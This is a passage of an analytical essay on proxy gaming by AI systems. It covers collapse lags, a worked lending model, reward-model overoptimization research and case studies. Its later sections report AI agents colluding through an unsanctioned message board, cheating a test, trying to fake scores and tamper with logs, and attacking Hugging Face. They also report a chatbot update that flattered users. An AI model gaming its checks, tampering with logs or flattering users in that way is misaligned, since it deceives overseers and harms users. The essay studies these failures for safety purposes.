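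Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo had in mind a failure that killed someone or lost millions of dollars, Hubinger a deployed system that caused obvious real-world harm. Shah was willing to count evidence from a laboratory if it could create a consensus among experts. Shah then gave probabilities for warnings of different sizes, assuming that progress had no sudden jumps and that nobody had solved the problem by the time sufficiently capable systems were doing a significant amount of work:

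| Size of warning | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, mostly a loss of trust | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | An AI blows up an enemy building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% |

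These are one person's judgments from the time of GPT-3, and whether they give reason to expect a useful warning depends on how large a warning people need. Someone who thinks only a failed takeover would change policy could accept all of Shah's numbers and still expect no useful warning.

Shah had earlier imagined a proxy failure that might serve as a warning. Developers train AI systems to earn tips. Customers trick the systems into giving them free food, then feel guilty and leave unusually large tips, so the systems let the trickery continue. A commenter replied that similar failures had already happened. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. Kokotajlo later made much the same complaint, that such examples are already evidence of danger but don't alarm most people.

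Hubinger and Kokotajlo's strongest arguments don't apply to ordinary proxy gaming, because they require systems that know they are misbehaving and can choose when to be caught. The lender's AI doesn't choose when it is caught. Copies of it will learn the same trick, but they serve different borrowers, so their failures won't all happen on the same day.

This can provide a good deal of warning. Suppose a thousand lenders install the same faulty model in the same month and collapse after 20 months on average, with a standard deviation of three months. The first will typically collapse around month 10, ten months before the average lender. If a recession hits all their borrowers at once and reduces the standard deviation to two weeks, the first collapse comes after about 18 months, and half the lenders have followed within another seven weeks. Lenders with identical models therefore won't necessarily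 fail at the same time, but a common shock can make lenders fail together even when their customers are quite different. Researchers can measure how often different models make the same errors.

### Decline without collapse

In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a third possibility, in which things get steadily worse without a recognizable collapse. He argues that a campaign can use trial and error to find messages that persuade someone to vote for a candidate. It is much harder to use trial and error to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves their vote, because nobody can quickly measure success. In his view, machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies.

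The same thing happens in other institutions. Police forces that aim to reduce reported crime may eventually suppress complaints and hide their own failures. Companies that maximize profit may turn to manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Legislators may get better at seeming to solve problems. Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by recognizing the gaming, improving the proxies and restricting the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, that work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that learn by trial and error. Those systems need an easily measured goal of their own.

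Christiano thinks there may never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails." He expects that people will really get richer for a while. Many will have a vague sense that something is wrong, but pushes for reform will be poorly directed, and experts will honestly disagree about whether life is getting better or worse. A country that slows down will fall behind the others economically and militarily. People will end up with little influence over where society is going, without any single event causing the loss.

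In this case the collapse lag never ends, because the failure never becomes undeniable, but the damage can still be enormous. An outcome that loses 2 percent of its value each year has lost about a third after 20 years and nearly two thirds after 50. A sudden loss of a third could well be better than this slow decline, because it would probably cause an outcry and a serious attempt at repair.

Whether proxy gaming ends in collapse or in endless decline depends partly on whether the institution faces a test outside the proxy that it can't avoid. A lender must pay its creditors in cash, which a good 90-day record doesn't provide. A police force that discourages people from reporting crimes faces no comparable test. Each victim knows about one crime, but nobody can count the unreported ones without an independent survey. If residents have also grown used to the new level of crime, they may not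 realize what they have lost.

The first part of the argument is the strongest. Trial and error does favor goals that are easy to measure, and AI makes trial and error much easier. Christiano gives little argument for his claim that improving the proxies will eventually become too hard for people, although the whole decline depends on it. AI could also help people understand what is happening and design better measures, and Christiano doesn't show that this help must fall behind.

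Writers now often call declines of this sort "gradual disempowerment". Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that the phrase lumps together several scenarios, only some of which make sense. The decline Christiano describes similarly lumps together gamed measures, people's shrinking ability to understand their institutions, and competition that disadvantages any country that slows down. Better measures would help with the first problem, but even a country that measured its own decline perfectly might be afraid to slow down alone.

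A slow decline might not stay slow. Christiano thinks that if influence-seeking systems become entrenched during the decline, people could rapidly lose control altogether. Even without such systems, a war or natural disaster could expose how little people can still do for themselves, after years in which every measure looked good.

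## A worked model of lag and damage

The two views disagree about how soon a failure comes and how large it is. The small model in this section can show which facts would favor one view over the other. Its numbers are invented, so it can't show how any real AI system behaves.

Take the lender with 10,000 loans again, and measure divergence as the percentage of its loans that are bad but still recorded as current. Three quantities describe the gaming:

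- *r* is the optimization speed, in percentage points of divergence a month. The original system, which reschedules 100 bad loans a month, has *r* = 1.
- *θ* (theta) is the amount of visible trouble that makes the lender take notice. Here it is 10 percent of the loans.
- *τ* (tau) is the outcome delay. Here it is six months, because rescheduling hides a bad loan for that long.

### One lender

At any moment the lender can see only the bad loans that the system rescheduled at least *τ* months ago. Divergence takes *θ*/*r* months to reach *θ*, and the lender finds out *τ* months after that. If exposure counts as the collapse, then:

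collapse lag = *θ*/*r* + *τ*

The system keeps rescheduling loans during the wait, so divergence at exposure is *r* times the lag, or *θ* + *rτ*. At *r* = 1 the lag is 16 months and 16 percent of the loans are bad when the lender finds out. At *r* = 10 the lag is 7 months, but 70 percent of the loans are bad, more than four times as many.

Divergence at exposure leaves out how long the damage went on. Struggling borrowers pay interest for nothing every month, so it also makes sense to add up the divergence over all the months before exposure. On a graph, this total is a triangle whose base is the lag and whose height is the final divergence:

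accumulated damage = ½ × (*θ*/*r* + *τ*) × (*θ* + *rτ*) = (*θ* + *rτ*)²/(2*r*)

One unit of damage is 100 bad loans hidden for one month. Damage rises from 128 units at *r* = 1 to 245 at *r* = 10.

Multiplying out the formula gives *θ*²/(2*r*) + *θτ* + *rτ*²/2. The first term is the damage done before divergence reaches *θ*, and it shrinks as the system gets faster. The other two are the damage done while waiting for outcomes to appear, and the last of them grows with speed. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero shows that the total is least at *r* = *θ*/*τ*, where divergence takes as long to reach *θ* as the outcomes take to appear. Raising the speed reduces total damage until *r* reaches that value and increases it afterward.

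For this lender, damage is lowest, at 120, when the rate is about 1.7 a month. The original system is a little slower, so a modest speed-up would reduce the damage. Any rate above about 2.8 a month does more damage than the original.

The result is very different if bad loans show up within a tenth of a month, or about three days:

| Outcome delay | *r* | Collapse lag | Divergence at exposure | Accumulated damage |
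|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 16 months | 16% | 128 |
| 6 months | 10 | 7 months | 70% | 245 |
| 0.1 months | 1 | 10.1 months | 10.1% | 51 |
| 0.1 months | 10 | 1.1 months | 11% | 6 |

With the short delay, the faster system does about an eighth of the damage, and divergence at exposure hardly changes. This is the early, low-damage failure that the first view predicts. The best rate is now 100 a month, so speed can increase much further before it starts to make the damage worse.

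Under the formula, whether better auditing or earlier outcomes reduces damage more depends on *r*. At *r* = 1, halving *θ* through better auditing cuts the damage from 128 to about 61, while halving *τ* by getting outcomes earlier cuts it only to about 85. At *r* = 10, better auditing cuts the damage from 245 to 211, while earlier outcomes cut it to 80. If the lender takes two months to switch off the faster system after discovering the problem, those months have the same effect as extra outcome delay and raise the damage to 405.

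The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a similar distinction in *Technology Speed Limits*, between learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, and learning by waiting. Some side effects in their model become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. They consider a firm that gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does, and a regulator who doesn't know how the firm learns. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the firm can scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Their model assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, which makes waiting more valuable than it would be for a system that a developer can withdraw.

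Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) conclude in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that society may need to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. In their model, a technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. The harm is proportional to the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a mistake more harmful. Early on, the new technology's growing advantage over the old one can outweigh this effect. But they assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Society can then learn only by waiting, and anyone who expects wide use to expose problems sooner would reject that assumption.

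### A thousand lenders

Now suppose there are a thousand lenders, each with a 5 percent chance of collapse every year, and a new lender replaces each one that fails. As before, correlation doesn't change the average, which is 50 collapses a year.

If the failures are independent, the first comes after about a week on average. The number of failures per year has a standard deviation of about 7, so it stays fairly close to 50. If a single shared cause makes all thousand lenders fail together, the average wait is about 20 years. A regulator would then have a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures in the first ten years, and might easily conclude that the lenders were safe.

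For the cases in between, let *ρ* (rho) be the average correlation between the errors of two systems, and let each system's error have variance *σ*², the square of its standard deviation. The variance of the sum of *N* errors contains *N* variances of *σ*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error, which Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write as:

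(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The first part shrinks as the number of systems grows, but the second doesn't depend on *N*, so adding systems can't bring the total below it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same result to yes-or-no outcomes, where *σ*² is *p*(1 − *p*) and *p* is the chance of a yes. For the lenders, *p* is 0.05.

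Dividing *σ*² by the variance of the average gives the **effective number** of systems, which is how many independent systems would vary as much:

effective number = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

When *N* is large, the effective number of lenders cannot exceed 1/*ρ* by more than a trivial amount. With *ρ* = 0.3, a thousand lenders have an effective number of about 3.3, and a million have almost the same.

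| Correlation *ρ* | Effective number of lenders | Average collapses a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 50 | 120 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 218 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect between any two lenders, more than triples the standard deviation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) use the same formula for panels of AI judges. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number summarizes lost information and doesn't mean that so few judges could replace the whole panel. Likewise, an effective number of 3.3 doesn't mean that only three lenders matter.

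The effective number also doesn't determine how failures are spread across years. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a model in which all the systems share one fate with probability *ρ* and are otherwise independent. If *ρ* = 0.3 for the lenders, about 50 collapse per year in 70 percent of years, none collapse in most other years, and all thousand collapse together about once in 67 years.

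*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a different model, in which each system's error depends on a common factor *U* and a part of its own, *ξ*:

*Z* = √*ρ* × *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ξ*

A lender fails if its *Z* falls below a threshold. The correlation between the hidden *Z* values, *ρ*, has to be about 0.63 to give a correlation of 0.3 between the failures themselves. At that value, about three lenders fail in a typical year, at least 150 fail in one year out of ten, and more than 600 fail in one year out of a hundred.

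These two patterns have the same average, standard deviation and effective number. But in most years, a regulator would have dozens of ordinary failures to study under the first and hardly any under the second. Hossain and colleagues found a related problem with judges. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

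A shared fault can also help, because the first lender to discover it can warn the others. Suppose all thousand lenders install the same faulty AI at an even pace over 16 months, and everyone stops using it once the first lender finds the problem. At *r* = 1, the first lender finds it in month 16. Some lenders have been gaming their proxy for the full 16 months and others have barely started, so average damage is about 43, a third of what the first lender suffers. At *r* = 10, the first lender finds the problem in month 7, before most of the others have installed the AI. Average damage is then about 36, even though the first lender suffers nearly twice as much as at *r* = 1.

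Staggered adoption therefore considerably strengthens the case for the first view, because it doubles the best rate from *θ*/*τ* to 2*θ*/*τ*. If all adopters install the AI in the same month, average damage returns to 128 and 245.

### Changing the assumptions

Divergence may not grow linearly. If it doubles at regular intervals, the outcome delay multiplies it instead of adding a fixed amount. Divergence that starts at 1 percent and doubles every six months passes 10 percent after about 20 months and reaches 20 percent by the time the lender finds out. If it doubles every two months, it passes 10 percent in under 7 months and reaches 80 percent by the time the lender finds out.

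Divergence may also never start growing. In the benign case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes, optimizing the proxy further keeps helping the true goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the common simplifying assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the true goal. They found that dependence doesn't change the type of outcome if extreme values of both are very rare. They also give an example with more common extreme errors, in which the rate of over-optimization depends on how common those errors are. So *r* depends on the errors in the proxy as well as on the speed of the system.

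The model also has no **ceiling** on damage apart from the total number of loans. Perhaps only 20 percent of borrowers are weak enough for rescheduling to help the proxy. The faster system then reaches that limit in two months and cannot affect more loans while the lender waits for outcomes. Accumulated damage is 120, slightly less than the slow system's 128. If the ceiling is below *θ*, the lender never notices. With 8 percent of loans affected, the damage could continue indefinitely, much like the decline without collapse that Christiano describes.

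The **detection** assumption fits real lending data least well. According to a *Comment* on credit scoring, lenders need at least a year to see a reasonable proportion of defaults, and they commonly use a scoring model for three years. With *τ* = 12 months, the best rate in the lender example falls to about 0.8 a month, and even the original system is too fast.

*θ* doesn't necessarily fall as lenders collect more data, either. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, studied 4.2 million US mortgages and found that young loans look safer than they are, because many that will default haven't yet. For the six youngest years of loans, models trained on defaults so far predicted default rates that were typically 59 to 66 percent too low. Some common methods for detecting change got worse with more data, because they correctly detected that the newest loans were different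 and then discarded the older ones. As the sample grew, one method's error rose to 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for a version that allowed for the loans' age.

Correcting for age helps, but the usual correction assumes that new loans default on the same timetable as old ones. Yin and colleagues prove that, for typical patterns of default, it underestimates the eventual default rate of loans that default more slowly. Payment holidays slow defaults down, so if an AI grants them, even the corrected rate could be too low. A lender could try to learn the new timetable from the new loans. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, two years into a seven-year period, estimating the eventual rate this way takes 58 times as much data as it would if the timetable were already known.

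*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested four monitors that don't use repayment outcomes, on data from 1.37 million consumer loans. When Solozobov simulated a change in who repaid, without changing the borrowers' applications, none of the monitors' readings changed, because the monitors use only applications and the model's scores. Lenders therefore can't count on such monitors to find this kind of gaming during the 12 to 36 months that outcomes can take.

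Damage also continues after exposure if **repair** is slow. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to AI and need retraining. In the model, the speed of adoption doesn't change how many workers are displaced, but retraining programs can handle only so many people at once. Shortening the main period of adoption from 14.6 to 4.4 years raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force from 8 to 26 percent. Speed adds less harm when retraining is extremely scarce, because many workers then leave even during a slow transition.

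A lender's staff have similar limits. If they can sort out 200 bad loans a month, they need 8 months for the slow system's 1,600 and 35 months for the fast system's 7,000. Counting the damage done while borrowers wait raises the totals to 192 and 1,470 and lowers the best rate from about 1.7 a month to 0.9. This change to the model supports the second view more than any other.

**Contagion** is missing from the model, so one lender's failure can't cause another's. The model does cover common exposure, with *ρ*, and another danger that Ross and colleagues list, imbalances that build up and unwind abruptly, with *r*. *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques* models links between banks and finds a state of strong contagion, in which early losses make further defaults much more likely. This state occurs when banks have too little capital or markets are extremely volatile.

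Proxy gaming could push lenders towards that state, because hidden bad loans leave them with less capital than their accounts show. A lender with 70 percent bad loans is easier to bring down than one with 16 percent, so speed could make failures more contagious as well as larger. Several channels may also reinforce one another. *A simulation of the insurance industry*, which studies insurers that use similar risk models, notes that the danger may grow disproportionately when channels interact.

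### Four questions for the evidence

These calculations all assume that the lender fixes the problem for good after the first exposure. Suppose it instead bans payment holidays, the AI finds another way to hide bad loans at the same rate, and the process repeats. The relevant measure is then the average damage per month, which is the accumulated damage divided by the lag, or (*θ* + *rτ*)/2, and it always rises with speed. Over ten years of repeated gaming, the slow system does 960 units of damage and the fast one does 4,200. The first view therefore holds only if failures lead to lasting repairs, because otherwise more speed does not help at any rate.

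Partial repairs can also increase the damage. If the ban halves the original system's rate to 0.5 a month, the lender takes 26 months to notice the problem instead of 16, and accumulated damage rises from 128 to 169. If the lender keeps the original rate and halves *θ*, damage falls to about 61.

Which view is closer to the truth therefore depends on four questions:

1. **How soon do outcomes show?** Speed reduces accumulated damage only while the outcome delay is shorter than the time divergence takes to become noticeable.
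2. **Do AI systems err together?** Evidence about the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the average correlation, because the same *ρ* can come with many small failures or almost none.
3. **Does failure spread?** If it does, even systems with independent faults can collapse together.
4. **Do repairs reduce the danger or hide it?** A repair that lowers *θ* or *τ* makes the next failure easier to catch, while one that only removes the visible symptoms may raise both.

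## Evidence on how soon gaming by AI systems shows

In the worked model, a faster system does less damage if its failures show quickly and more if they show late. Real proxy failures have taken from a few days to several years to come to light. The cleanest measurements come from training experiments, because researchers can check performance on the true goal at any time, which companies that deploy AI can rarely do.

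### Where true reward peaks

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, which serves as a proxy for people's actual preferences.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system is optimized more strongly against this proxy. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then check the gold score, which served as the true reward, for any answer that a proxy model scored highly.

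The simplest method they tried is called best-of-*n*. The chatbot writes *n* answers, and the one with the highest proxy score wins. A larger *n* takes the chatbot further from its original behavior. Gao and colleagues measured this as a distance *d*, the square root of a standard statistical quantity called the KL distance, which for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. True reward, which they set to zero at the start, followed this curve:

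*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* is how quickly true reward improves at first, and *β* is how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down. Setting the derivative, *α* − 2*βd*, to zero puts the peak at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where true reward is *α*²/(4*β*). At twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers generated (*n*) | Distance *d* | True reward |
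|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watches only the proxy sees no peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

One of Gao and colleagues' test questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten tries, the winning answer was "A sponge". With a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, which got almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a negative true reward. Results for single questions are noisy, though. With 30,000 tries, the winner was an answer about potholes, and its true reward was slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold model is evidently a proxy too, and they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture any mismatch between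 the labels and what people want.

### Speed and the timing of checks

A faster system reaches the peak sooner, but the peak stays at the same distance and height. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot step by step toward higher-scoring answers, the best-fitting curve was *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1). Gao and colleagues found that the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d*, its square root, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A company that runs four times as many steps a day therefore reaches the peak in about a quarter of the time.

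Whether it stops there depends on how often it checks the true reward. Let *x* be the distance covered so far as a multiple of the distance to the peak. Dividing the formula by its peak value gives true reward as a share of the best attainable:

*x*(1 − log *x*)

Suppose true reward peaks ten days into a run, and people judge the chatbot's answers once a week. True reward is at 95 percent of its peak after the first week and 93 percent after the second, so people would notice little at either check. A run four times as fast passes the peak after two and a half days. By the first weekly check, it has gone 2.8 times the distance to the peak, and true reward is slightly lower than before training began. The failure is much easier to see than in the slower run, but the whole benefit of training is already gone.

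Developers often add a penalty for distance as a precaution. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect on true reward as stopping the run early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Developers can also replace the reward model partway through with one trained on fresh human judgments. Assuming that *α* and *β* stay the same each time and that distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that using *k* reward models in turn gives a true reward of *d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*), which puts the peak *k* times as far away. By the same formula, a run that goes four times as fast needs new reward models four times as often to end up at the same point on the curve. Computers can speed up the training steps, but each new reward model still needs judgments made by people.

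Collecting more judgments at the start helps, but too slowly to solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't describe the improvement with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the highest true reward they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, this formula explained 99 percent of the variation, compared with 57 percent for a straight line. A plain logarithm, which also grows very slowly, fit almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

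Their theory also suggests that *d*², the square of the distance a company should optimize, should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this is taken literally and comparisons carry over perfectly from one prompt to another, doubling the safe distance requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. A company that started with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion.

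True reward also rises and then falls when a chatbot is trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments used as a stand-in for true reward.

Gao and colleagues also tried a larger chatbot, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It started out better and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but the study compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer fit once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

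### Sudden falls as agents become more capable

Capability mattered much more in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting. As the agents became more capable, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

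In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The true goal is short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Small agents merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger agents stop on the ramp and never merge, so the cars on the highway keep their speed. Because those cars outnumber the stopped one, the average speed rises even though the people in the stopped car are stuck.

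In the COVID simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes the political damage from restricting people who can't yet see an outbreak. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it a success. So the count of five failures depends partly on how the researchers defined the true goal.

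The abrupt falls appeared between one model size and the next rather than over time. A company could therefore use a flawed proxy for years without trouble, then see it fail suddenly after upgrading to a larger model. Extrapolating from smaller models would not warn the company. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not either, because Pan and colleagues found that the two correlated well in most of their settings, even where agents were gaming the proxy.

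They also tested whether software could spot a gaming agent by comparing its actions with those of a smaller agent that people trusted. On their measure, guessing scores 50 percent and a perfect detector scores 100. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60 percent on at least one task. On every task, at least one scored above 70 percent, but a company without access to the true reward wouldn't know which one to rely on.

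These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who compared chatbots at the same distance from their starting point. Pan's team let agents of each size get as much proxy reward as they could, and a larger network may find a strategy, such as stopping on the ramp, that a smaller one never finds.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, agree with them too readily, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday. Staff monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions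 to limit the harm. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus recognized the problem about three days after the rollout began and had removed the update after about five.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings had probably made the flattery worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

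Several checks failed to stop the release. The standard tests of the model's behavior looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was a poor check on whether training had gamed the ratings, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and choices between answers, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the favorable numbers. It had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

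This case gives some support to the view that wide use exposes gaming quickly. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the problem became clear within two days of the full release. But a larger trial of the same kind might not have helped. OpenAI concluded that its trial hadn't collected the right signals, so more users would have made the same misleading result more precise. The public release probably exposed the problem better because people could read the flattery and complain about it in their own words, and many remembered how the model had behaved a week earlier.

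The three-day lag was for a change that OpenAI itself called noticeable. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before this update, so some of the gaming may well have started earlier. If the company had reached the same point through ten small updates, users would have had no sharp contrast to complain about. The short lag also doesn't mean the damage was small, because restoring the old model would not help someone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment on the updated model's advice.

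### Agents that cheated in plain English

Cheating is easiest to catch when testers know the right answer and can run the same test many times. Suppose an AI agent cheats in 63 percent of runs, and the runs are independent. A tester then has about a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once in three runs. If it cheats in only 1 percent of runs, the tester needs about 300 runs for the same chance. More runs don't help if the tester doesn't recognize the agent's way of cheating.

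Cheating can be obvious and still go unnoticed, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026. A large group of the company's agents cheated on a test of hacking ability and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the process. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside inquiry by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

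The agents hid the cheating from the scoring system but not from one another. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, note that the agents wrote in English or something close to it, on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents had been using the message board since May. Leech and Fraser, who are sharply critical of OpenAI, say the company repeatedly failed to detect what was happening over two months.

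The scale of the attack took even longer to establish. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people first put the number of attacking agents at one or two. The outside investigators' review, which appeared in late August with OpenAI's own report, put it at roughly 700 and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

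A reviewer could have found the agents discussing cheating without reading all 70,000 messages, which would take one person about 29 weeks at one message a minute and forty hours a week. Leech and Fraser say that more than 700 of the 1,196 agents that found the board used it to discuss cheating. Someone who picked five of those 1,196 agents at random and read what they wrote would have had about a 99 percent chance of seeing such discussion. OpenAI had the evidence on its own machines, but no person or program was looking there. Such a check would work only while agents keep writing openly, which they may stop doing if developers train them against the cheating they detect.

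In this incident, OpenAI's agents tried to manipulate the system that scored them, whereas the chatbots in Gao and colleagues' experiments only drifted toward responses that the proxy scored wrongly. There is therefore little reason to expect the agents' true performance to follow the smooth curve found in those experiments.

### A health-care algorithm that used cost to measure need

Another proxy failure affected millions of patients and lasted for years. US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely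 used examples. The software's stated purpose was to predict health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 percent qualified for the program automatically. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

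The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their need for care. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and jobs, and to distrust of the health system and bias within it.

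This differs somewhat from the gaming in the other cases. The gap between the algorithm's proxy and its goal was there as soon as a hospital began to use it, and the algorithm didn't learn a trick or drift further from the goal. The case is still a good test of whether automation and scale expose a bad proxy, and here they didn't. The study's first scores were for 2013, and the paper appeared about six years later, in October 2019.

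More patients would only have made the algorithm look better, because the industry judged it by the proxy, cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how well they predicted costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, which seems right for a check against cost. Obermeyer and colleagues also used a fairly conventional method, but they compared the scores with illness.

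Delayed outcomes don't explain why the bias went undetected either. Hospitals recorded diagnoses and test results in the same year as the costs, so they could have made the comparison almost at once. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It had far more data than it needed to detect the problem, but someone first had to think of checking for it.

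Individual patients and doctors were badly placed to question the algorithm's scores. A patient who missed out on the program couldn't see that a healthier person had got in. Doctors reviewed many patients with lower scores and could recommend them for the program, but 19.2 percent of the people who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, predictions and training goal together, which outside researchers can rarely do with a commercial algorithm.

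Fixing the bias was much easier than discovering it. The researchers and the manufacturer tried training the same kind of model to predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. They didn't need more data or a new statistical method.

### What separates fast exposure from slow

The deployed systems differ most in who could see the failure without doing any research:

| Case | Where the failure was visible | What the usual check measured | Time before exposure |
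|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | In a single answer | Users' ratings, which were also part of the reward | About 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' message board | In messages on OpenAI's own systems | Test scores, which the agents were trying to fake | About 2 months |
| Health-care algorithm | Only in a comparison of many patients | Medical costs, the proxy itself | About 6 years |

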